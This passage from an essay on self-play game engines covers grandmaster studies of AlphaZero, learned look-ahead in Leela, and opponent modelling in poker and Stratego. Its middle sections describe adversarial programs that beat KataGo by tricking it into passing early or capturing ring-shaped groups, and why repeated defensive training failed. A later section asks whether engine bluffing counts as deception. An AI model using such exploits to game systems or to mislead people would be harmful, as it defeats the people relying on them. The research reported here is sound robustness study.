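| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The journal version lists 15 final puzzles for the fourth player but a gain of only 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 correct out of 16 (44 per cent). The pooled result is almost the same either way. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player counts the first-phase puzzles twice, because the players saw them again with solutions.

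All four players improved, and solving nearly half of such hard puzzles is a good score. But together they gained only 11 correct answers, and five of those came from the player who started with none and so could not have scored lower.

Of the 13 concepts, players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. If studying had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to go either way, eight or more improvements would happen about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small, because with eight gains, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the spread between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published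 standard error implies.

The study also had no control group of comparable grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero solutions, or none at all. The artificial students effectively had a control group, because some of them trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The final puzzles might also have been slightly easier by chance.

A player who has just seen twelve strange solutions might start looking for strange moves, whatever concept the puzzles were meant to teach. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players always look for surprising ideas and so should be harder to influence this way. That is plausible, but the players never learned which puzzles shared a concept, so they would have picked up a general lesson such as "AlphaZero puts less weight on material than I do" much more easily than three or four separate ideas.

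The scoring has the same ambiguity. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That move is usually a good one, but some positions have several good moves, so a player could gain points just by getting better at predicting which one AlphaZero would choose. Evaluating the moves with a different strong engine could have shown whether the players' new moves were better than their old ones.

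Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one. Players below grandmaster level would be much easier to recruit, but the researchers suspect that only experts at the edge of human knowledge can learn such concepts from examples alone.

### New concepts or new weights?

The study counts both entirely new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. The examples fit the second kind much better. AlphaZero seems to use mostly the same chess concepts as grandmasters, but it gives less weight to material and switches play between sides of the board more readily than they do.

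In another puzzle, White's queen and rooks have gathered near Black's exposed king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the opposite side of the board. A human player would hate to give Black this time to recover, but it's the only plan that keeps White's advantage. People understand both attacking and regrouping, but they expect regrouping to be wrong in this kind of position.

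Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early which concepts belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero formed these links independently. If so, $M - H$ contains mainly different judgements about when familiar ideas apply. These judgements are still knowledge, and the grandmasters may have learned some of them, but they are much less alien than a concept with no human counterpart.

There could be stranger concepts that the method can't find. It searches only for directions in the activations that a weighted sum can detect, attributes each plan to one concept, and keeps only the concepts that a weaker network can learn quickly from examples. The last restriction favours concepts close to what that network has already learned. McGrath and colleagues couldn't interpret most of the patterns they found in AlphaZero's later layers, and the grandmaster study doesn't explain them.

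### A ring of stones

The evidence for knowledge that only humans have is easier to assess, because it consists of games that the engine lost. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine. The program loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players.

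The attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and trained only on its own side's moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters. The attacker started with random parameters, so it played early, weak versions of KataGo first. Against the full-strength version, it would have lost every game and learned very little.

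The attacking program first learned to exploit how games end. It got KataGo to pass too early, in positions where the computer scoring rules gave the attacker more points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the trick never worked again.

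A new attacker, trained against this repaired version, gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring and then captures the entire ring. A connected group is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and its estimate often falls only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

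More search helps, but surprisingly little:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

At ten million simulations, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The attacker used 600 simulations per move throughout.

These win rates also give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which measures how much the best possible opponent could gain against a player beyond what perfect play by both sides would give. Let $u(\pi', \pi)$ be the average result for a player $\pi'$ against $\pi$, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and let $u^*$ be the result of perfect play. Then

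$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - u^*$$

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 per game. If perfect play gives an even result, KataGo, one of the strongest Go players in the world, has an exploitability of at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the attacking program's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have used the attack against several more engines, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The attacking program, which had trained only on KataGo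 and kept predicting the wrong replies, won just 3.5 per cent of its games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1 per cent against Leela Zero.

KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring, but it is debatable whether this counts as something only humans know. Professionals had used KataGo for years without noticing the weakness before a machine found it. Once somebody points out the ring, though, even a beginner can learn to defend it. People count the empty points around a group in the same way whatever its shape, while KataGo evidently uses a method that usually gives the right answer but fails for rings.

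Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring intact in only one. A few groups of activations in layer 26 changed sharply, while those in the previous layer hardly changed. So the activations contain some information about the ring, but the network fails to turn it into a correct evaluation. A probe for rings might well have succeeded on this network, and it would have been badly misleading to conclude from this that KataGo could evaluate them correctly.

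### Three attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08 per cent of its training games to start from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. Players online later contributed more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. Because people chose these starting positions, later KataGo networks are no longer strictly free of human data.

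The original attacker soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move. It was still capturing rings, in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more extensive defensive training would work better. They attacked newer KataGo networks that had trained on many more of the hand-written positions. They also trained their own defender over nine rounds, adding a new attacker each round, and the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker.

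| Defence | KataGo's search per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% (a new trick without rings) |
| Hand-written positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More hand-written positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against trained attackers | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against trained attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

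KataGo needs only about 64 simulations per move to play at a superhuman level, so all of these defenders were far stronger than any person in normal games. The attackers took much less computing to train than their targets, and the one that won 81 per cent of its games took less than 5 per cent as much.

In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to beat the attacker it had just faced, usually in more than 95 per cent of games. The next attacker changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it, and won again. A person would hardly notice these differences. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defender learned only the versions of a ring in danger that it had seen, not the general idea.

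In the trick that doesn't use rings, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a line of play that relies on taking one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this blunder even though one of its hand-built inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

Convolution's small filters might make it hard to recognise a large ring, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of a professional player but also lost to ring attacks.

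As of the January 2025 version of their paper, no defence had withstood newly trained attackers, although the better-defended networks were harder to beat at high levels of search. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so later KataGo networks could be stronger. In March 2026, Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* still treated such blind spots as a problem to prevent with better training methods.

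### Locked positions in chess

Some chess positions are ones that people understand at a glance but that should be hard for an engine. One example is a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break through, however large its advantage. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of AlphaZero and creative chess, includes test positions based on a fortress named after the physicist Roger Penrose.

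White has only a king and four pawns in the Penrose position. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, a lead of 29 points on the usual count. But Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns and have no moves. The three bishops can move, but only on dark squares, and every white pawn stands on a light one. White can move the king between light squares forever, so the game is a draw as long as White does not capture a rook, which would open the wall.

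An evaluation that depends on material will be far off here. With the illustrative weight of 0.2 per point used earlier to predict AlphaZero's value output, White's 29-point deficit gives a value of −1.00, a certain loss, when the correct value is 0.

Search can't easily correct the mistake. Black's advantage looks as large after ten moves of shuffling as it did at the start, so every simulation returns roughly the same wrong value. The draw becomes official only through repetition or the fifty-move rule, which takes a hundred half-moves to apply.

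The test set varies the position to check whether an engine can identify the reason for the draw. In one version, Black gets a fourth bishop, which increases Black's lead and changes nothing else. In another, White is ahead on material with nine light-squared bishops but still can't make progress. Elsewhere, a knight on b6 deprives Black of a fortress. A person can judge all of these the same way, by seeing which pieces can move and on which colour.

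These positions are weaker evidence than the KataGo games, since an engine can misjudge a fortress and still hold the draw. As White in the Penrose position, it only has to keep moving its king. A wrong evaluation would hurt it earlier in the game, by leading it to miss a chance at a fortress when losing or to allow one when winning.

### Why self-play leaves these gaps

A self-play engine learns from the positions that it reaches against itself, and each kind of position counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If a share $f_k$ of the training positions is of kind $k$, and the average loss on them is $\ell_k$, the total loss is

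$$L = \sum_k f_k\, \ell_k$$

Suppose dangerous rings appear in one position in a million and the predicted value is as wrong as it can be, +1 when the true result is −1. The squared error is 4, which adds 0.000004 to AlphaZero's loss. A tiny improvement in ordinary positions could reduce the loss far more. The Penrose position is even rarer, because Black would need to promote pawns to extra dark-squared bishops and then trap nearly everything else.

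Self-play adds to the problem of rarity because the same network plays both sides. If it rates a ring as safe, it won't defend the ring, but it also gives a low prior to the moves that would attack it. The ring survives, and if its owner wins, the result supports the mistaken value. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that an engine has little incentive to explore when its opponent has the same strength and reasons the same way, so it can settle on a faulty way of judging which groups are in danger.

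They reach this explanation mainly by elimination, after the transformer showed that convolution wasn't necessary for the weakness. They didn't train an engine of the same design without self-play and attack it the same way. Adding human games might not help much, because dangerous rings seem to be rare in human play too. Otherwise, the professionals who used KataGo would probably have discovered the problem. People can handle unfamiliar shapes because they know a rule that applies to every shape, and a network that copied their moves wouldn't necessarily learn that rule.

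Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In one classic version, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. AlphaZero and KataGo instead play mainly against their current or recent selves, with limited computing power, in games far too large to explore fully. Wang and colleagues point out that some researchers had still expected exploitable weaknesses to fade as engines improved, because strong players in real games tend to rank in a consistent order. The KataGo attack instead produces a circle like rock, paper, scissors: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

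One possible remedy is to train against many different opponents, which Wang and colleagues expect to make engines more robust but also to take more computation. The opponents would have to win in different ways. Tseng and colleagues' final defender had trained against nine attackers, but all nine won by capturing rings.

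## How a self-play engine represents its opponent

A self-play engine only ever trains against itself, but it still has to allow for an opponent. An opponent model is any representation of what the other player may do, know or intend. The term can cover very different things, as a well-known beginner's trap in chess shows. After 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6 3.Qh5, White threatens to take the pawn on f7 with the queen, which would be checkmate. An opponent model for this position might contain any of the following:

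- The available replies and their consequences. The pawn move 3...g6 stops the mate and attacks the queen. The knight move 3...Nf6 also attacks the queen, but it allows the mate.
- The habits of one particular player. A club rival might have faced this queen move five times and answered 3...Qe7 every time.
- A human model, which captures what is specific to people. Beginners often play 3...Nf6 because they notice the attack on the queen and overlook the mate, whereas experienced players almost never do.

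An opponent's available replies follow from the rules, so every strong engine has to take them into account. To learn a rival's habits or beginners' typical mistakes, an engine would need some record of how those players behave. Without one, it could list every reply to 3.Qh5 but would have no information about which players are more likely to choose the losing one.

### One network plays both sides

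AlphaZero has no separate component for predicting its opponent. McGrath and colleagues explain that the network always receives the board from the point of view of the side to move. When it is Black's turn, the program turns the board around and enters Black's pieces in the input grids for the player's own pieces. The search finds Black's likely replies by running the same network as if it were playing Black.

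Suppose that White is choosing a third move and the search considers 3.Qh5. One simulation might go like this, with invented numbers:

| Step | Side to move | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | The search tries 3.Qh5 |
| 2 | Black | The policy gives 3...g6 a prior of 0.70 and 3...Nf6 a prior of 0.02, and the search follows 3...g6 |
| 3 | White | This position is new, and the network gives it a value of −0.05 for White |
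| 4 | | The program adds −0.05 to the record of 3.Qh5 and +0.05 to the record of 3...g6 |

The sign changes in the last step because what is slightly bad for White is slightly good for Black. When a later simulation tries 3...Nf6, the network gives the resulting position a value of 0.98 for White. The record of 3...Nf6 is then −0.98 from Black's side, and the search stops choosing it. If 199 simulations continue with 3...g6 and one with 3...Nf6, the average for 3.Qh5 is

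$$\frac{199 \times (-0.05) + 0.98}{200} \approx -0.045$$

If the quiet move 3.Nf3 averages 0.05, the engine plays that instead.

A player that models human opponents might choose differently. If 30 per cent of beginners answer 3.Qh5 with 3...Nf6 and the rest play 3...g6, the queen move has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × (−0.05), or about 0.26, which makes it the better choice against a beginner. AlphaZero's search can't account for how often people play each reply, because it favours the replies that look best for Black.

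The engine chooses moves as if its opponent were a copy of itself. This is a cautious assumption as long as the network's evaluations are right, because a weaker reply only leaves the engine better off than predicted. But it makes the engine miss some easy wins against weak players. It also fails when both copies misjudge the same positions, as happened when KataGo lost to a program that modeled KataGo specifically.

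Noise and random move choices in AlphaZero's training sometimes make the copies of the engine that play each other err, so the value output reflects games between slightly erratic players. But these errors are introduced at random, and nothing makes them resemble those of a tired or inexperienced person.

### Mate threats in AlphaZero's network

The network itself seems to do some lookahead, in addition to the explicit lookahead of the search. One of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues programmed, `has_mate_threat`, records whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move. Probes for this concept become more accurate all the way through the network's layers.

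McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network represents both its own and its opponent's potential moves, along with their consequences. They think the network has learned to look ahead at least one move itself, rather than leaving all of the look-ahead to the search. This would make sense given the loss, because the policy has to match the results of a search that has already examined the opponent's replies, and it can do this better if it anticipates those replies.

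Some of the patterns that researchers extracted from the network without starting from a list of concepts also represent the opponent's possible moves. One shows where the opponent's pieces can move diagonally. Another, in the third layer, shows how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges.

Like other probes, probes for mate threats might partly detect a related feature, such as an exposed king. Even a network that detected mate threats perfectly would represent only the available replies, because whether a checkmate exists depends on the position, not on who is playing.

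### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a chess network uses information about future moves when it chooses the next one. They studied a Leela Chess Zero network without search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can investigate what it stores on each one.

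The network, T82, is not strictly a self-play engine because, according to Jenner and colleagues, it learned from searches by an earlier Leela model. Its training therefore resembles that of Leela's J networks, despite the T in its name. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), who examined the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, say that Leela's training games come from self-play, so T82's training still counts as free of human data.

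To find positions where simple rules of thumb would fail, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had generated from human games. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50 per cent, while a tiny network with 390,000 parameters gave none of them more than 10 per cent. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict, which meant that the tiny network gave it at least 50 per cent. About 22,500 puzzles passed. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

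For each puzzle the researchers made an altered position, for instance by adding a pawn or moving a piece. They chose changes that ruined the solution but hardly affected the tiny network's preferences. Then they ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. If Leela's probability $p$ for the correct move fell, that square must have held information that the network was using. They measured the fall in log odds:

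$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the example, the rook's future square h4 should matter if the network looks ahead. Across all the puzzles, replacing the layer 10 activations on the square where the solver's second move would land lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Replacing those on the most influential of the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

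A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, each of which computes a weight for every pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues found one head in layer 12 that often carries information from the landing square of the later move to that of the immediate move. Setting the weight between those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. When the researchers stopped those heads from passing on what a piece could do after the later move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles used for this test.

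They also trained a probe to name the landing square of the solver's second move. Counting the opponent's reply, this is the third move of the sequence, so they call the square $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(\mathbf{h}_y^\top U^\top V\, \mathbf{h}_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Here $t_1$ is the landing square of the first move and $\mathbf{h}_y$ holds the activations for square $y$. The matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ are fitted, and the softmax turns the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The 92 per cent figure comes from puzzles that have one forced solution and that Leela solves, so it may not hold in ordinary positions.

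### Where is the opponent's reply?

If Leela looks two moves ahead, it should have to represent the reply in between. But Jenner and colleagues found that the landing square of the opponent's move had no comparable effect. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended their tests to longer puzzles and found the same for the opponent's next reply:

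| Move in the sequence | Player | Effect of replacing activations on its landing square | Can a probe find the square? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Solver | Strong in many puzzles | Yes |
| Second | Opponent | No clear direct effect | Yes |
| Fifth | Solver | Depends heavily on the type of puzzle | Yes, less accurately |
| Fourth | Opponent | No clear direct effect | Yes, but less accurately than for the fifth |
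| Seventh | Solver | Small | Only slightly better than in an untrained network |

Leela's activations contain information about the opponent's replies, but researchers haven't shown how the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons why their experiment didn't find an effect. The replies in their puzzles are usually obvious, partly because the researchers chose puzzles that way. Also, removing the opponent's best reply from the network's calculation wouldn't make the solver's first move look any worse. The experiment measures how far the correct move's probability falls, so it could easily miss a working model of the replies.

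Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela had no clear preference between two lines of play. Disturbing the square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, which suggests that it compares alternatives. He acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A LessWrong post, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, also disputes that Jenner and colleagues' evidence shows an algorithm or a form of reasoning. Still, the experiments show that information about the later move affects the choice of the first one.

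Leela doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Signs of look-ahead remained in these puzzles, including a 79 per cent success rate for probes of the later move. The last layers had shifted towards safer moves, and about 87 per cent of these puzzles required a sacrifice.

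The researchers then altered the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network, which recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. Favouring safety is probably right in most self-play positions, but Leela also does so in puzzles where it is wrong. This tendency reflects how dangerous an opponent's threats usually are, and it is the same whether the opponent is a grandmaster or a beginner who won't notice the threat.

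Leela could in principle learn something about a particular opponent during a game. Its input normally includes the seven previous positions, which show the opponent's last four moves, and a terrible blunder among them would suggest that more might follow. Jenner and colleagues retrained the network to work without this history because it complicated their experiments. The retrained version was just as strong, both at solving puzzles and in games against the original, so Leela evidently doesn't need a record of how its opponent has been playing. However, the original network's output sometimes changed a lot when they altered the history, for reasons they couldn't identify.

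### Why a poker program bluffs

Both chess players can see the whole board, so a chess engine doesn't need to model what its opponent knows. In poker, each player holds cards that the other can't see, and a player with a weak hand can bluff by betting as if it were strong. A player can calculate how often to bluff from the payoffs alone, without understanding people.

Suppose the pot contains 1 unit and one player may bet 1 more. That player's hand is either certain to win or certain to lose if the players compare cards. The other player doesn't know which, and must respond to a bet by either paying 1 unit to call or folding and giving up the pot.

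Let $b$ be the share of bets that are bluffs. A caller wins 2 units against a bluff and loses 1 against a strong hand, so the average gain from calling is

$$2b - (1-b) = 3b - 1$$

The average gain from calling is zero when the fraction of bets that are bluffs is $b = 1/3$. If the bettor bluffs more often, the other player profits by calling every time. When half the bets are bluffs, each call gains 0.5 units on average. If the bettor bluffs less often, the other player can fold every time, so the bettor's strong hands never earn more than the pot.

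Now let $c$ be the share of bets that the other player calls. A bluff wins 1 unit when the other player folds and loses 1 when they call, so its average gain is

$$(1-c) - c = 1 - 2c$$

Bluffing breaks even when the other player calls half of the bets ($c = 1/2$). It loses money if they call more often, and if they call less often, the bettor should bluff with every weak hand. When a third of the bets are bluffs and the other player calls half of all bets, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

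The same calculation works for other amounts. For a pot of $P$ and a bet of $B$, bluffs should make up $B/(P+2B)$ of bets, and the other player should call $P/(P+B)$ of all bets. These shares depend only on the sizes of the pot and the bet, not on how people play. With a bet of half the pot, a quarter of bets should be bluffs and the other player should call two thirds of all bets.

A model of how humans play would help the bettor win more from players who depart from these frequencies. Against someone who calls 70 per cent of bets, each bluff loses 0.4 units on average, so the bettor should never bluff. But an opponent who notices that the bettor has stopped bluffing can start folding to every bet.

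Self-play can learn the right amount of bluffing, but an engine that simply adapts to its copies' current play may go in cycles instead. If the copies fold too often, bluffing works and the engine learns to bluff more. The copies then learn to call more, bluffs start to lose, and the cycle begins again. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes such cycles as a common problem when players have hidden information. The paper's solution is to keep the policy fairly random and change it quickly at first, then reduce both the randomness and the size of the changes as training continues.

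### Working out what the other player holds

A player who faces a bet also has to estimate how likely a bluff is. If $P(h)$ is the probability that the opponent held hand $h$ before acting, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that they would take action $a$ with that hand, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,\pi(a \mid h')}$$

If the bettor has a strong hand half the time, and bets with every strong hand and half of the weak ones, then 100 hands produce on average 50 bets with strong hands and 25 bluffs. A bet therefore lowers the probability of a weak hand from one half to one third.

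A self-play engine's estimate of what its opponent is holding depends on $\pi$, the opponent's strategy. The engine can use its own strategy for $\pi$, which gives it a detailed model of the opponent's possible hands but assumes that the opponent plays as it does. If one in three of the engine's own bets is a bluff, it will estimate the same rate for a human opponent who never bluffs.

Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, few enough for a program to keep a probability for each. Brown and Sandholm's Libratus beat top professionals at the two-player version, and their Pluribus reached a superhuman level with more than two players. Both programs computed their strategies through self-play, without records of human games. Sokota and colleagues place both programs among methods that reason from public information, and note that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden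 information grows.

### Hidden pieces in Stratego

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it fights another piece. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, far too many to list a probability for each.

DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned by self-play, was the first strong Stratego program. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it reached third place among players on the Gravon games site. DeepNash's network has four outputs: the value of the position, the initial arrangement, the piece to move and where to move it. None of these predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, so whatever DeepNash infers about them remains implicit in its activations.

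Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, makes these predictions explicitly. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. Both started from scratch and trained on 163 million games of self-play. The researchers then trained a third network, the belief network, on games between copies of the finished player. It receives what one player can see and predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces, one after another. Self-play makes this training easy because the program that runs the game has a record of what those pieces are.

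Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate many complete boards consistent with what it has seen. It plays out each candidate move on these boards, with its move network choosing for both sides, and averages the values of the resulting positions. In its main match, it ran 1,000 of these playouts, each 40 half-moves deep, and took about 1.26 seconds per move.

As in chess, the program treats its opponent as a copy of itself, but here that assumption affects its estimate of what the opponent is holding as well as how they will play from now on. Sokota and colleagues state that the resulting values approximate those of self-play, whoever the actual opponent is. The only allowance they describe for human opponents is dropout, a standard and very general technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They used it on the belief network to help it cope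 with positions that the program's own style of play wouldn't produce.

The quality of the copies that a self-play engine trains against matters a great deal. In one test, the researchers replaced the learned arrangements with random ones, and the program became weaker. They think this was partly because the move network had learned bad assumptions about where opponents put their pieces. The program's expectations come entirely from its training games, so they are useful against people only if good human arrangements have something in common with its own.

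A self-play engine can apparently represent its opponent well enough to win. Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more national titles than any other Dutch player, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly, and he was offered a $100 bonus for each win. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

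*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar success in an online strategy game where players can't see everything their opponent does. After seven days of self-play on four graphics processors, the agent beat one of the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

These results are strong evidence that an engine can outplay experts at games with hidden information without having learned anything about people. Such an engine might win even more often if it adjusted to a person's habits. It doesn't need to predict human moves to win, and that ability is tested separately.

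### Is bluffing deception?

A bluff can count as deception if deceiving someone means acting in a way that leads them to believe something false, and profiting from it. In the example, the other player initially thinks a weak hand is as likely as a strong one. A bluff lowers their estimate of a weak hand to one third, which is further from the truth, and sometimes makes them fold the better hand.

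Over many hands, however, a well-informed opponent correctly believes that one bet in three is a bluff. The bettor hides which bets are bluffs but doesn't mislead the opponent about how common they are. A person who thinks computers never bluff is wrong about this, and the engine benefits from the mistake without having any information about what that person thinks.

An engine trained without human data can still mislead people in ways that the rules of a game reward. It is much harder to tell whether the engine represents the other player's beliefs or aims to change them. Ataraxos's belief network predicts which pieces the opponent has, and an engine could bluff well with only these predictions and a policy that has learned which moves tend to win. Ataraxos's move network might also represent what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's own pieces, but its results against people can't show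 whether it does. Researchers could test this by probing the network for those beliefs and then altering the relevant activations to see whether it bluffs differently.

Bluffing at a calculated frequency is much simpler than deception that depends on knowing the victim. A con artist picks a story that a particular person will want to believe, and changes it if the person becomes suspicious. In every game against Niemeijer, Ataraxos chose its moves the same way it would have against a copy of itself.

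## How well a self-play engine predicts and plays with humans

Self-play might give an engine a model of how humans play, even though it doesn't need one to beat them. If so, the engine should predict human moves about as well as a network trained on human games, and its activations should differ between strong and weak human players. It should also play well with people, and against people far weaker than itself, despite never having played with or against humans in training.

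### Professional moves in Go

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's predictions of professional moves with those of a network of the same design trained to imitate amateur games from the KGS Go server. The human-trained network's top-ranked move matched the professional's in 54.3 per cent of positions. AlphaGo Zero's network matched 49.0 per cent after the three-day run, and the larger network from the 40-day run matched 51.3 per cent. Both self-play networks came close without training on human games, even though an early position in Go has more than 300 legal moves.

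The comparison slightly favours AlphaGo Zero, because the other network was trained on amateur games and then tested on professional ones. On new amateur games, the other network's accuracy was 60.4 per cent. Silver and colleagues do not report AlphaGo Zero's accuracy on amateur games.

AlphaGo Zero may even be better than the human-trained network at predicting who won a professional game. The paper's text states the opposite, but the errors it lists are 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 and 0.180 for the two AlphaGo Zero networks. Always predicting an even game would give an error of 0.25. The human-trained network was at a disadvantage because its training gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight to avoid overfitting. Still, AlphaGo Zero could predict the winners of professional games without having learned how professionals play.

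### Amateur moves in chess

Professionals make few bad moves, so an engine should predict their moves more accurately than most people's. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how well chess engines predict the moves of ordinary players. They sorted Lichess games into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and collected about 500,000 positions for each group. They left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

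"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" compared Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish with Maia, a set of networks based on AlphaZero's design and trained to predict human moves. Each Maia network trained on 12 million games between players in one rating group. Leela's version numbers in the table come from its own internal scale, which doesn't correspond to Lichess ratings.

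| Engine | Best accuracy | Rating group where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, version 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, version 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela, version 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, version 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100s | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500s | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900s | 52.9% | 1900 |

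For players rated between 1100 and 1900, every Maia network predicted human moves better than every version of Leela and Stockfish. Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the rating it had trained on. Leela's accuracy hardly varied with the players' rating. Its version 2700 matched about 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

A weak engine doesn't necessarily predict weak human players well. Leela's early version 1000 plays weakly but had the lowest accuracy in the table, because a half-trained engine's mistakes differ from the ones people make. Limiting Stockfish's search also makes it weaker without making it more human, and its stronger versions were better at predicting players of almost every level.

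Leela's strongest version chose the same move as the 1900 Maia, an engine that imitates club players, in 63 per cent of positions. It matched Stockfish at depth 15, another strong engine, in only 47 per cent. This may be partly because Leela and Maia have similar networks. If so, an engine's design affects which moves it prefers as well as which concepts it learns.

### Why strong engines match so many moves

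Let $h(a \mid s)$ be the share of people who play move $a$ in position $s$, and let $a_s$ be the move that an engine predicts. Over $N$ positions, its expected accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} h(a_s \mid s)$$

A perfect human model would always name the most popular move. A strong engine names the move it considers best, which is often the same one. The following example uses invented numbers:

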